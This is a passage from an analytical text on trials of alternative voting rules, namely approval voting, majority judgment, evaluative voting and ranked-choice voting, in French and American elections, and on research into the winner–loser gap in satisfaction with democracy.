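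The 2007 trial also produced a different winner. Nicolas Sarkozy led the official first round with 31% of the national vote, followed by Ségolène Royal with 26% and the centrist François Bayrou with 19%. When the experimental results were corrected to represent the whole country, Bayrou came first under approval voting with 43%, ahead of Royal with 42% and Sarkozy with 36%. Because Bayrou's lead over Royal was so narrow, the result is stronger evidence that approval voting made him a serious contender than that it would have made him president.

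### Verbal grades and full rankings

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised majority judgment and tested it at three polling stations in Orsay in 2007. Under the rules set out in *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011), each voter grades every candidate as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or to Reject. A candidate's majority grade is the median of the grades they receive, and the candidate with the best majority grade wins.

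Many candidates will share a majority grade, so the rule needs a tie-break. All three leading candidates in Orsay, for example, had a majority grade of Good. A candidate gets a plus if more voters graded them above their majority grade than below it, and otherwise a minus. A plus beats a minus. Between two candidates with a plus, the one with more grades above the majority grade wins. Between two with a minus, the one with fewer grades below it wins.

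| Candidate | Graded above Good | Graded below Good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 44.3% | 30.6% | Good, plus |
| Royal | 39.4% | 41.5% | Good, minus |
| Sarkozy | 38.9% | 46.9% | Good, minus |

Bayrou won under majority judgment, although he had come third in the official vote at these polling stations. But majority judgment does not always elect the Condorcet winner. At one of the three polling stations, Royal won under majority judgment, even though the grades imply that Bayrou would have beaten her head-to-head with 53.5%.

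Most participants took about a minute to grade all twelve candidates, and only 19 of the 1,752 ballots were invalid. A third of voters gave their highest grade to more than one candidate, which a plurality ballot does not allow. Balinski and Laraki say participants seemed very glad to have a way to judge every candidate. The method's inventors led the team that ran the trial, and the team's impression is weaker evidence than the questionnaires from the other 2007 trial.

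Ranking proved harder. In Faches-Thumesnil, where Farvaque, Jayet and Ragot asked voters to rank the twelve candidates, 7% of ballots were invalid and only 41% of the valid ones ranked everybody. The winner also depended on how the rankings were counted. Sarkozy won under ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, but Bayrou won when the candidate with the most last places was eliminated instead. Yet ranked-choice voting was the most popular of the four rules on the 2012 website described earlier. People may like the idea of ranking candidates more than actually ranking a dozen of them in a polling booth.

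### Which scale people liked in 2012

In a 2012 trial, every participant tried approval voting and one version of evaluative voting, with a different scale in each town. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues then asked participants which method they preferred (*Compte-rendu de l'expérimentation des votes par approbation et par note*, 2012).

| Town and scale | Approval | Evaluative | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
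| Saint-Étienne (0, 1, 2) | 26% | 38% | 25% | 11% |
| Louvigny (−1, 0, 1) | 25% | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| Strasbourg (0 to 20) | 35% | 28% | 26% | 10% |

Evaluative voting was more popular than approval voting in the two towns with short scales but less popular in Strasbourg, which used a scale from 0 to 20. That scale was familiar from French schools, but it drew the most complaints that the new rules were complicated. The ballots support those complaints. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) found that on 8.9% of Strasbourg ballots, voters gave a candidate they had not approved a higher grade than one they had. The figure was below 4% in the other towns.

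Support for adopting the rules is harder to estimate. Just over 60% of those who answered for each rule said it could be used in presidential elections, but many people skipped the question for at least one rule. Among all 2,009 people who returned a questionnaire, 42% said approval voting could be used and 36% said evaluative voting could. These are minimum figures because people who skipped the question were not necessarily opposed.

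### Correcting for who takes part

The towns are not typical of France, and within each town some people are more willing to take part than others. The 2012 participants who revealed their official vote were much more left-wing than their neighbors.

| Candidate | National vote | Vote at the five polling stations | Participants' stated vote | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 0.7 |
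| Sarkozy | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.4% | 1.9 |
| Le Pen | 18.0% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 3.1 |
| Mélenchon | 11.1% | 13.5% | 16.6% | 0.7 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| Joly | 2.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 0.4 |

Participants did not vote like the country as a whole, so Baujard and colleagues weighted each experimental ballot. They took the national vote share of the candidate the participant had voted for and divided it by that candidate's share among participants. An approval from a Marine Le Pen voter therefore counted about eight times as much as one from a Joly voter. The weighted sample matches the national vote, but about 76 people represent the 18% of voters who chose Le Pen. If Le Pen voters who agree to take part in a university experiment are more moderate than the rest, the weighted results will make Le Pen voters as a whole look more moderate than they are.

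For the 2002 election, Laslier and Vander Straeten instead estimated how readily approvals of each candidate became official votes. They gave Jean-Marie Le Pen, Marine Le Pen's father, a value of 1.16 and the Socialist Lionel Jospin 0.73. According to their model, someone who approved only these two had a 1.16 ÷ (1.16 + 0.73), or 61%, chance of voting for Le Pen officially. They then used the candidates' values and the national result to estimate how many people would have approved each candidate. Le Pen came fourth in this estimate, although he had unexpectedly beaten Jospin to second place in the official first round.

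These corrections apply to the candidates' results. The 2012 figures on which rule people liked are unweighted and probably overstate support for the new rules, because Sarkozy's voters were underrepresented among the participants, and on the 2012 website his supporters were the most attached to the official system.

### Broad support against strong feelings

After correction, François Hollande won under every rule tested in 2012, but the order behind him changed considerably.

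| Candidate | Official vote | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 20 | −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Sarkozy | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Le Pen | 3rd | 5th | 5th | 6th | 8th |
| Mélenchon | 4th | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Bayrou | 5th | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Joly | 6th | 6th | 6th | 5th | 5th |

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting* distinguishes "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, from "inclusive" ones, who have support across much of the electorate. Le Pen and Sarkozy belong to the first group, and Bayrou, Hollande and Jean-Luc Mélenchon to the second. Evaluative voting favors inclusive candidates for two reasons. Voters can support several candidates at once, so a candidate gains from being many people's second choice. Also, under the official rule, many voters abandon a candidate they like for one with a better chance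 of reaching the runoff.

This resembles the preference for compromise among Ambuehl and Bernheim's planners, who were choosing for other people. But the French voters only graded candidates one by one, and the compromise came from adding up the grades.

### Why a negative grade changes the result

The scales −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 are mathematically equivalent, because lowering every grade by one reduces all the totals by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. But voters grade differently on the two scales, because many are reluctant to give a candidate a negative grade.

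Changing the numbers on a grading scale can change the winner even if no voter's opinion changes. Suppose 100 voters grade two candidates from 0 to 2. A divisive candidate gets 2 from 40 voters and 0 from the other 60, for a total of 80. A little-known candidate gets 2 from 10 voters, 1 from 30 and 0 from 60, for a total of 50. If the scale runs from −1 to 1 instead, the divisive candidate's 60 critics are still willing to give the bottom grade, now −1, and the total is 40 − 60, or −20. But if 40 of the 60 voters who gave the little-known candidate the bottom grade now choose 0 because they have nothing against that person, that candidate's total is 10 − 20, or −10, which is enough to win.

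Similarly, in 2012 Le Pen fell from fifth on the 0, 1, 2 scale to eighth on the −1, 0, 1 scale, behind Eva Joly and two minor candidates. This was partly because the researchers counted a blank as 0, which was the lowest grade on the first scale but the middle grade on the second, so candidates whom voters left ungraded automatically did better on the second. The towns using the two scales also had different electorates, and weighting may not have fully corrected for this.

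The 2017 trial dealt with both problems by counting every blank as the lowest grade and randomly giving people at the same polling stations different scales. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports that negative grades still helped minor candidates and hurt major ones, especially those who divided opinion. The effect therefore comes at least partly from how voters respond to a minus sign.

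Long scales have a different drawback, which is that voters can gain influence by exaggerating. On a scale from 0 to 5, someone who honestly gives a favorite 5 and the main rival 3 puts the favorite two points ahead, while someone who tactically gives the rival 0 puts the favorite five points ahead. Baujard and colleagues found that voters differ in how far they do this, so some votes count for more than others. They say that voters prefer longer scales and negative grades, but warn that these features may undermine the principle that every vote should count equally. The 2012 answers only partly support the claim about preferences, since the 21-point scale was the least popular and the scale with a negative grade was no more popular than the 0, 1, 2 scale.

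Baujard and Lebon (2020) collected 3,853 approval ballots from 13 polling stations in four cities for *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*. They argue that people who deserted the traditional parties in 2017 had not necessarily rejected them, because the official ballot let them choose only one candidate.

### The same winner in 2022

In 2022, every participant in the Strasbourg trial tried approval voting, along with either evaluative voting on a scale from −1 to 4 or majority judgment. *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg* (Igersheim, 2022) reports which rule they preferred. This time they could also say they preferred the official rule.

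| Preference | Approval and evaluative ballot | Approval and majority judgment ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 26% | 26% |
| The graded rule | 26% | 27% |
| Both new rules | 26% | 24% |
| The official rule | 14% | 17% |
| Neither new rule | 9% | 6% |

About three-quarters of participants therefore liked at least one of the new rules, but none was clearly the most popular. Reformers who wanted to replace the official system could not tell from this trial which rule to propose.

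Voters at the Strasbourg polling stations were unusually left-wing. Mélenchon won 42% of their official vote, compared with 22% nationally, and came first under every rule in the uncorrected results. Le Pen came third officially but between ninth and eleventh under the other rules, while the Green candidate Yannick Jadot rose from fourth to second.

*2022 French Presidential Election* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2025) used a survey representative of the national electorate. It found that the same candidate would have won under the official system, approval voting, evaluative voting and majority judgment. The order of the candidates was also fairly similar under the official vote and two of the other rules, in clear contrast to earlier French trials. The unchanged winner was less unusual, since the corrected results for 2002 and 2012 also put the eventual president first. Baujard and colleagues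 attribute the new similarity in rankings to a change in how French voters see the candidates. Who gains from a rule evidently depends on the candidates and the electorate as well as the counting method, so the results of one election are a poor guide to the next.

They also warn that results under majority judgment can jump abruptly. A median can only move by a whole grade, so a few votes can make a large difference, as the Strasbourg ballots illustrate. Of the 421 people who graded Emmanuel Macron there, 207 chose Acceptable or better and 214 chose Poor or worse, so his majority grade was Poor. If four people had moved him from Poor to Acceptable, his majority grade would have been Acceptable. A losing candidate's supporters might find that hard to accept, although a close plurality election can also be decided by a few votes.

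A separate online trial, whose data appear in *Voter Autrement 2022*, had 2,308 participants and included the Borda rule, ranked-choice voting and one-to-one comparisons. It tested a wider range of rules than the polling-station trials could, but lacked their realistic setting.

### Other countries

In January 2008, Carlos Alós-Ferrer ran a trial of approval voting in the German town of Messel, alongside a state parliament election. He and Georg Granić later described the trial. Parties in a state parliament can share seats and form coalitions, whereas a French presidential election has one winner, so findings about which French candidates gain from approval voting may not apply to German parties.

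In Latvia, by comparison, voters' marks count towards the election result. Voters choose a party list and can then add a plus to a candidate's name, cross it out or leave it alone, which amounts to a three-level scale. But they grade only candidates of the party they have already chosen, so they don't have to accept a rival party winning because of those marks.

### Liking a ballot and accepting its winner

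People who disliked the idea of a French trial could decline to take part. In 2012, 1,759 participants said they liked at least one of the new rules, which was 90% of those who answered but only 41% of the people who had voted at those polling stations. The true share among all these voters could be anywhere from 41%, if nobody who didn't answer liked any of the rules, to 95%, if all of them liked at least one. Weighting the answers by official vote can't determine the true share, because two people who voted for the same candidate may have different opinions of experiments and voting reform.

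Those who did take part had nothing to lose, so they could enjoy expressing themselves without worrying that a generous grade for a rival would keep their favorite from winning the presidency. In a binding election, parties would tell them how to vote tactically, and different candidates might stand. Baujard and colleagues make a similar point in their 2012 report, declining to treat even the corrected figures as a forecast.

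Because the trials did not produce a real result, the organizers could withhold the candidates' experimental scores. In 2007 they did so until late June, so people who filled in the questionnaire on election day could not have been judging the rules by who had won. But nobody had to accept a defeat, so the trials contain no direct evidence about losers' consent.

The German survey of invented election results offers some indirect evidence. Voters objected most when a party they strongly disliked entered government. Approval and evaluative voting tend to lower the ranking of divisive candidates, so they might produce fewer winners whom large groups cannot tolerate. Those candidates' supporters may see it differently. Someone who voted for Le Pen in 2012 would have seen her drop from third to eighth because the scale allowed negative scores, and could reasonably suspect that its designers had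 intended this.

Winning without a majority could also be a difficulty. The French runoff always gives the president more than half of the valid votes, and Sarkozy won with 53% in 2007. Under the corrected approval results for that year, Bayrou would have become president with the approval of only 43% of voters. If voters can give negative grades, a winner could even have a total below zero. Baujard and Igersheim avoided negative grades in 2007 partly because they thought such a total would be an unsatisfactory basis for a president's legitimacy.

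Participants who found approval voting clear and enjoyable might still have objected if it had elected Bayrou, who came third in the official first round. To find out, researchers would need to study voters whose candidate lost a binding election under a new rule, as has happened to some Americans under ranked-choice voting.

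## What American voters think of ranked-choice voting

Most Americans who have just used ranked-choice voting tell pollsters they like it. But when researchers ask Americans to try both ranked-choice and plurality voting in a survey, about three-quarters prefer voting for one candidate. In 2024, voters in several states rejected proposals to adopt ranked-choice voting.

Maine and Alaska use ranked-choice voting in state and federal elections. FairVote, a group that campaigns for the rule, counts 51 cities, counties and states that have it, up from 10 cities in 2016 (Oberstaedt and Buskey, 2026, *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row*).

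### People who have just used it

Fort Collins, Colorado, held its first ranked-choice election in November 2025, with seven candidates for mayor. The following week, Triton Polling interviewed 288 people who had voted. FairVote's *Poll* (2026) reports that 72% were satisfied with their experience of ranked-choice voting, and 69% said it was easy, while 17% disagreed. It also reports that 62% wanted to use it in more types of elections. The margin of error was 5.8 percentage points, so a majority of the city's voters very probably wanted this too.

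FairVote and another advocacy group, RCV for Colorado, commissioned the poll. Their press release gives the percentages without the exact questions, which makes the 72% hard to interpret. Someone can be satisfied with an election because it offered more candidates than usual, or because their preferred candidate won. Both the new mayor and the runner-up also spoke in favor of ranked-choice voting during the campaign, so the runner-up's supporters had not heard their candidate attack it.

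A sponsor also chooses which questions to study. *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries* (Hutchinson and Mohamud, 2025), a FairVote report, checks whether the rule delivered "its intended benefits", such as majority winners and more civil campaigns. Voters could rank candidates in 38 contests that June. An opponent might have started with how many ballots ran out of ranked candidates before the final count.

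Sponsorship can't be the whole explanation, though. When San Francisco first used ranked-choice voting in 2004, researchers at San Francisco State University found that about three in five in-person voters and more than three-quarters of absentee voters preferred it to the old runoff system. These voters were therefore not comparing it with plurality voting. None of these polls measured the effect of sponsorship, which would require asking similar voters the same questions under different sponsors' names.

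Some surveys include people who have never used ranked-choice voting. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting Civility Study* (2014) reports that 61.8% of respondents in ranked-choice cities supported it, compared with 49.3% in other cities. FairVote's *What do Voters Think of Ranked Choice Voting?* describes a later survey of four ranked-choice cities in the San Francisco Bay Area and seven other Californian cities. Comparing cities in the same state removes some differences in local politics. But cities that adopt ranked-choice voting probably had more supporters to begin with, so the 12.5-point gap in the 2014 study may overstate how much using the rule increases support.

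An experiment can deal with this problem by randomly assigning who ranks candidates. New America's *RCV is Neither Panacea nor Catastrophe for Minority Representation* describes one in which people who ranked invented candidates for city office at first trusted the electoral process less than people who voted under plurality. Six weeks later, 530 participants voted again, and the lower trust had disappeared. However, everyone ranked the candidates in the second round, so there was no plurality group for comparison.

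Voters' reports that they understood the ballot also need some caution, because ballots are secret and researchers can't compare them with what people say. New America's *The Voting Experience* points out that some respondents may have cast an incomplete or invalid ballot and still report that they understood the rule well. Local election officials are more pessimistic than voters and tend to believe that many people do not understand the rule.

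### Trying both ballots in a survey

*Ranked-Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste*, a brief by political scientists Joseph Anthony and David Kimball for the Electoral Reform Research Group, describes an experiment with 1,000 American adults in autumn 2020. Each respondent voted twice on five real presidential candidates, once by choosing one and once by ranking them. The order of the two votes was random. After each vote, respondents rated the method's fairness and ease on four-point scales.

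Respondents rated both methods positively and the single vote slightly higher, with an average score for ease of 3.54, compared with 3.37 for ranking. When they had to choose, though, 78% preferred the single vote. More than 70% had given both methods the same score for ease, so at least 48% of all respondents found the two equally easy and still preferred to vote for one candidate. Most of these people did not find ranking difficult but apparently saw no need for it.

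Almost half of the same respondents (49%) thought it very or extremely important for the winner to have a majority, which ranked-choice voting is meant to provide. Only 21% thought it mattered little or not at all. Half the sample read a longer description explaining that a plurality winner may lack a majority and that ranked ballots transfer until a candidate has one, but this made no difference to the fairness ratings.

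In *Support for Ranked Choice Voting and Partisanship of Voters*, Anthony, Kimball and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with nearly 15,000 people, including about 4,000 Latinos, 4,000 Black Americans and 4,000 Asian Americans. The data come from the 2020 Collaborative Multiracial Post-Election Survey, whose interviews took place between April and August 2021. Respondents voted on possible 2024 presidential candidates, first from a list of four and then from a list of ten. They rated their satisfaction with each method from 0 to 10 and then answered the question "which way of voting do you prefer?"

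| Respondents | Satisfaction with ranking | Satisfaction with single vote | Prefer ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.3 | 6.6 | 19% |
| Latino | 6.0 | 6.9 | 26% |
| Black | 6.3 | 7.1 | 23% |
| Asian American | 6.0 | 6.8 | 31% |

A longer description of a voting method slightly lowered satisfaction with it, by about 0.2 or 0.3 points, but did not change which method people preferred. Reading that studies show ranked voting "helps elect more women and people of color" raised the share preferring it by 10 to 15 points among Latino, Black and Asian American respondents, but by only 3 or 4 points among white respondents. Reading that ranked voting confuses some voters had almost no effect, except among Black respondents, where the share preferring it fell by 4 points.

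Other experiments gave similar results. Anthony and colleagues describe one by Lindsay Nielson, published in 2017, in which people voted on fictional candidates. Ranking the candidates did not make people more supportive of ranked-choice voting, and participants did not think its outcomes were fairer than plurality's. In two further experiments, André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi offered people a choice of single-vote, approval, ranked and score ballots, and the single-vote ballot was clearly the most popular.

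For *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked-Choice Voting*, a master's project at Duke University, Barkley (2025) randomly gave eligible voters either a single-choice ballot or one of five versions of a ranked ballot, listing five candidates from the 2024 election. Voters with ranked ballots were less satisfied with the voting method but more satisfied with the outcome, which they considered fairer, regardless of their own preferences. They were also more likely to feel that the ballot had captured what they wanted.

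These differences are modest. According to Barkley's conference slides, the 923 participants were recruited online with the chance to win a gift card, and the result on satisfaction with the method was null, with a slight drop only when all the ranked groups are combined. The results do suggest that surveys disagree partly because people asked about the ballot think about the effort of filling it in, while people asked about the outcome consider whether it reflects what voters wanted. Anthony and Kimball asked only about the method, and their respondents had no election result to judge.

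Ballot design also mattered. Only a grid ballot with poor instructions made people significantly less confident that officials would count their vote correctly, so opinions of ranked-choice voting may partly reflect how the ballot is designed.

### Who likes it

Age is the most reliable predictor. The figures below come from Anthony and Kimball's 1,000 respondents.

| Group | Prefer ranking to the single vote |
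|---|---|
| Aged 18–25 | Just over 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6.5% |
| Democrats | 28% |
| Republicans | Less than 7% |
| College degree | 31% |
| No more than high school | 17% |

In the larger survey, older people were less favorable toward ranked-choice voting in all four racial groups. After controlling for education, party and other differences, the gap between the youngest and oldest respondents ranged from 16 points among Latinos to 30 among Asian Americans. In the smaller survey, older respondents were more likely to value a majority winner, so indifference to majorities does not explain their dislike of ranking.

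Party matters less consistently. Among white respondents, strong Democrats were 20 points more favorable to ranked-choice voting than strong Republicans. The gap was 12 points among Asian Americans, and party made no difference among Black and Latino respondents. Blais, Plescia and Sevi found little or no relationship with party.

Studies conflict on whether opinions differ by race. Anthony and colleagues found that white respondents viewed ranked-choice voting least favorably, but most earlier studies found small differences or none. In San Francisco in 2004, Black voters reported more confusion than white voters.

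### When the leader is overtaken

Suppose 46 of 100 voters rank a Republican first, 45 a Democrat and 9 an independent. The Republican wins under plurality. Under ranked-choice voting, the independent is eliminated, and if six of those nine ballots transfer to the Democrat and three to the Republican, the Democrat wins 51 to 49. More voters get the finalist they prefer, which is the main argument for the rule. But the Republican's supporters have seen their candidate lead the first count and then lose, in what political scientists call a come-from-behind victory.

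In 2018 a Democrat came from behind to unseat a Republican congressman under ranked-choice voting in Maine's second district, and the state's Republican Party became even more hostile to the system. Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come‐from‐behind victories under ranked‐choice voting and runoff*, studied how people react to such a result. Around the 2020 election, they recruited 3,471 registered voters from across the country through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them results modeled on the Maine race under plurality, ranked-choice voting or a runoff between the top two candidates. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States Brief* describes the experiment in more detail.

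Respondents were less satisfied with ranked-choice voting than with plurality. A come-from-behind victory reduced their satisfaction considerably under ranked-choice voting but only slightly under a runoff. To the researchers' surprise, respondents did not mind when a plurality winner lacked majority support.

Both runoffs and ranked-choice voting let a candidate overtake the leader. In a runoff, voters return to the polls to choose between two candidates, so everyone can see why the result changed. Under ranked-choice voting, officials get the new result by recounting ballots already cast. This difference may explain part of the dissatisfaction with ranked-choice voting. Cerrone and McClintock's measure can't isolate its effect, however, because it averages seven kinds of rating, including fairness, legitimacy, ease of use and comprehensibility, so a rule could score badly just because it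 is harder to follow.

Studying losers' consent would require comparing people whose candidate was overtaken under ranked-choice voting with people whose candidate lost under plurality. The brief gives averages for all respondents and some figures by party. Under ranked-choice voting, 51% of Republicans were dissatisfied with the result, compared with 42% of independents and 37% of Democrats. Many Republicans would probably have disliked the rule whoever won, since 65% of them opposed any change to American electoral rules, compared with 12% of Democrats. They might also have been reacting to a defeat like the one in Maine.

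Gutiérrez, Simmons and Transue (2022) proposed in *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes* that ranked-choice voting would increase support for democracy and for the candidates, even among people whose preferred choice loses. They reported that a survey experiment gave some support to the claim that taking part in a ranked-choice election affects voters' attitudes. Supporters of minor candidates may mind losing less if their ballots transferred to a finalist, but voters whose favorite led the first count but then lost don't have that consolation. Average attitudes among all losing voters could therefore improve while the supporters of an overtaken candidate become angrier.

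Such reversals are rare. Lockwood, writing for the advocacy group Rank the Vote, estimates that they have occurred in about 4% of American ranked-choice elections. But they can have lasting political effects. Cerrone and McClintock report that the vast majority of places that had a reversal in their first or second use of ranked-choice voting later repealed the rule or saw a visible attempt to repeal it. Places with runoffs did not have this pattern. A determined group of opponents is enough to start a repeal campaign, so a campaign is weak evidence about how most voters felt. Opponents can also organize without a reversal. Mary Peltola led on first choices and won Alaska's special election of August 2022, and the state has voted on repeal twice since then.

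### What voters did at the ballot box

Ranked-choice voting was on the ballot in several states in November 2024. Ballotpedia's *Results for ranked-choice voting (RCV) and electoral system ballot measures, 2024* lists the final votes. In a top-four or top-five primary, candidates from all parties compete on one ballot, and the four or five with the most votes advance to the general election.

| Place | Proposal | Votes in favor |
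|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | Adopt ranked-choice voting | 73% |
| Nevada | Adopt it with a top-five primary | 47% |
| Colorado | Adopt it with a top-four primary | 46% |
| Oregon | Adopt it | 42% |
| Idaho | Adopt it with a top-four primary | 30% |
| Alaska | Repeal it and the top-four primary | 49.9% |
| Missouri | Ban it, along with voting by noncitizens | 68% |

Oregon's vote is the clearest statewide evidence of what voters think of ranked-choice voting, because the other measures combined it with another issue. Missouri's result is the hardest to interpret, because people may have voted for the ban on ranked-choice voting mainly to stop noncitizens from voting.

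The proposals failed even though supporters raised $19.5 million in Colorado against opponents' $650,000, and $10.7 million in Oregon against $14,000. The spending may even have done some harm. Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024) refers to exit polls in which voters thought the reform was complicated and relied heavily on large out-of-state donors. Deb Otis, FairVote's research director, suggested that people facing a long ballot had defaulted to voting no on unfamiliar ideas. This is a form of status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements. Opinion also changed in Nevada, where 53% of voters had approved the same proposal in 2022. The state constitution requires voters to pass such an amendment twice.

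Support ranged from 30% to 47% in the four states that rejected a clear proposal to adopt ranked-choice voting. That is mostly higher than the 19% to 31% who preferred ranking in the survey experiments, and well below the 62% of Fort Collins voters who wanted to use it more. Participants in the experiments spent a few minutes with two ballots and saw no campaign. State voters heard months of arguments from both sides, including claims about results, which moved opinion in an experiment much more than an explanation of the count did. Fort Collins had chosen to use ranked-choice voting, and its voters had already been through an election under it.

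People who have used ranked-choice voting can find it easy and still vote against it, so high ratings for ease are a poor guide to whether people want to keep a voting rule. Oberstaedt and Buskey cite a 2024 survey, published by a local group that campaigns for ranked-choice voting, in which 84% of Alaska voters said it was simple. In that year's election, 49.9% voted to repeal it, and the repeal failed by 743 votes. If the survey was representative, at least a third of voters found the system simple but voted to repeal it.

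Alaskans voted again in November 2026 on whether to repeal ranked-choice voting, and kept it by a final count of 54% to 46%, according to Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*. This was the widest margin of the state's three votes on the system since 2020, when 50.6% approved it. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, explains that the repeal would also have restored party primaries and removed rules on disclosing the sources of political donations. The campaign included a dispute over a retired teacher named Dan Sullivan, who had qualified for the Senate race against the incumbent senator of the same name. The dispute concerned ballot access, but it gave critics an example of how candidates could manipulate the new system.

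The larger margin fits the idea that voters grow to like ranked-choice voting as they use it. It might equally reflect the disclosure rules, a different campaign, or differences in who votes in midterm and presidential elections. Cerrone and McClintock found that people unfamiliar with ranked-choice voting were especially dissatisfied with it, while those very familiar with it were about as satisfied as people very familiar with the other rules. But people who already like a reform may take more trouble to learn about it.

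Ranked-choice voting has done much better in local votes than in statewide ones. Ballotpedia counts 67 local proposals to adopt it between 1965 and 2023, of which voters approved 52. In November 2026, Longmont, Colorado, and Irvine, California, adopted it, while Honolulu rejected it (Winger, 2026, *Ranked Choice Voting Leads in Longmont, Colorado and Irvine, California*). Campaigners can choose cities where they expect to win, and only cities that adopt the rule hold ranked-choice elections. Polls of people who have just used it therefore leave out places like Honolulu, where voters might have liked it less.

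## How losers judge democracy under different electoral systems

The American polls mostly report averages for all voters, including those whose candidate won. Cross-national researchers look at losers separately, using surveys that ask people in dozens of countries how they voted and how satisfied they are with democracy. They mainly compare proportional representation with plurality and other systems that favor large parties. We can learn little from their work about approval voting or the Borda rule, because hardly any country uses either in national elections.

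### Calculating the gap

Surveys usually ask respondents how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country, with four possible answers from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied". Some surveys use longer scales, so *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the four answers become 100, 67, 33 and 0. Researchers calculate the winner–loser gap by subtracting the losers' average from the winners', usually after adjusting for age, gender and education.

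A gap can be small because losers are happier or because winners are less happy, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Invented country | Winners' satisfaction | Losers' satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Proportional, with happier losers | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Proportional, with less happy winners | 60 | 50 | 10 |

To estimate whether the electoral system affects the gap, researchers use an equation like this one:

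satisfaction = *a* + *b* × loser + *c* × PR + *d* × (loser × PR)

"Loser" is 1 for people on the losing side and 0 for winners, and "PR" is 1 in countries with proportional representation and 0 elsewhere. So *a* is the satisfaction of winners under plurality, *b* is the difference that losing makes under plurality, and *c* is the difference between winners under the two systems. The last term, the interaction, applies only to losers under proportional representation, and *d* is how much that system narrows the gap between winners and losers.

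In the invented example, *d* is 10 in both comparisons of a proportional country with the plurality one. But *c* is 0 in the first comparison and −10 in the second, so the difference for losers, *c* + *d*, is 10 points in the first and 0 in the second. A study that reports only *d* therefore can't show that losers are more content.

### Who wins under a coalition

Most researchers count people as winners if they voted for any party in the government. This is simple when one party governs alone, but coalitions can take weeks to form. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) classified voters by the state of the coalition talks on the day of each interview and left out 11 elections in which the winner was still unclear.

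Voters whose party stays out of government count as losers, but they may feel that they won. The Dutch Labour Party came first in 1977 and 1982 but ended up in opposition, according to *Consensualism, Democratic Satisfaction, Political Trust and the Winner-Loser Gap* (van der Meer and Kern, 2019), so its voters count as losers. So do supporters of the Sweden Democrats in 2014, although their party's share of the vote rose from 5.7% to 12.9%. In *Are people more satisfied with democracy when they feel they won*, Daoust, Plescia and Blais report that voting for a party that joins the government is strongly, but far from perfectly, related to feeling like a winner. They conclude that this feeling doesn't explain why winners are more satisfied with democracy.

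The usual definition, which counts all of the government's voters as winners, could also make gaps look smaller under proportional representation. Van der Meer and Kern describe a study by André Blais and colleagues in which supporting a junior coalition partner did no more for people's satisfaction than supporting an opposition party with seats in parliament. Suppose that average satisfaction is 70 among the leading party's voters and 60 among everyone else. If the leading party governs alone, the gap between winners and losers is 10 points. If half of the government's voters support a junior partner, the winners' average falls to 65 and the gap to 5, even though losers are no more satisfied.

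Surveys taken soon after an election can miss much of the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers. *Sore losers on election night?* (Bäckström 2025) used surveys that happened to be under way during 21 European elections and found that losers' satisfaction did not drop immediately after the result. When the government changed hands, supporters of the old government at first remained somewhat more satisfied than supporters of the new one, and a new gap took a few weeks to appear.

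### Smaller gaps where parties share power

In 1997 the political scientists Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared majoritarian democracies, which concentrate power in one party or bloc, with consensual ones, which spread it among several. In the more consensual countries, losers were more satisfied with democracy and winners were less satisfied, so the gap between them was smaller.

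In their 2005 book *Losers' Consent*, Anderson and four other researchers compared winners' and losers' satisfaction across electoral systems. *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction* (Farrer and Zingher, 2018) reports that their data came from 11,815 people in the 15 countries that belonged to the European Union in 1999. Losers were about 5 points less satisfied than winners on the 0–100 scale. Anderson and colleagues then divided the countries into four groups, from the most proportional electoral systems to plurality, and found that this gap was smaller in the more proportional groups. However, the groups averaged fewer than four countries each, so a single unusual country could have had a large influence on the result.

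Proportional representation might improve losers' views of democracy by giving their parties a share of seats close to their share of the vote. The UK Independence Party won 12.6% of the vote in Britain's 2015 election but less than 0.2% of the seats. Two years later, the Dutch Freedom Party won 13.1% of the vote and 13.3% of the seats. Neither party joined the government, but Freedom Party voters had more representatives to speak for them.

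Van der Meer and Kern nevertheless found the evidence ambiguous when they reviewed two decades of research. Several studies confirmed that gaps were smaller in consensual democracies, but two found no difference, and in another the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for economic inequality. The evidence was weakest for electoral systems. For example, Julian Bernauer and Adrian Vatter found smaller gaps in countries with broad coalitions and frequent referendums, but not in those with more proportional elections.

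*Political support among winners and losers* (Martini and Quaranta, 2019) analyzed 162 surveys from 30 European countries between 2002 and 2015. Losers were on average 7 points less satisfied than winners on a 0–100 scale. The gap ranged from about 2 points to 13. It was among the smallest in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Finland and Belgium, and among the largest in Cyprus, Hungary, Croatia, France and Spain.

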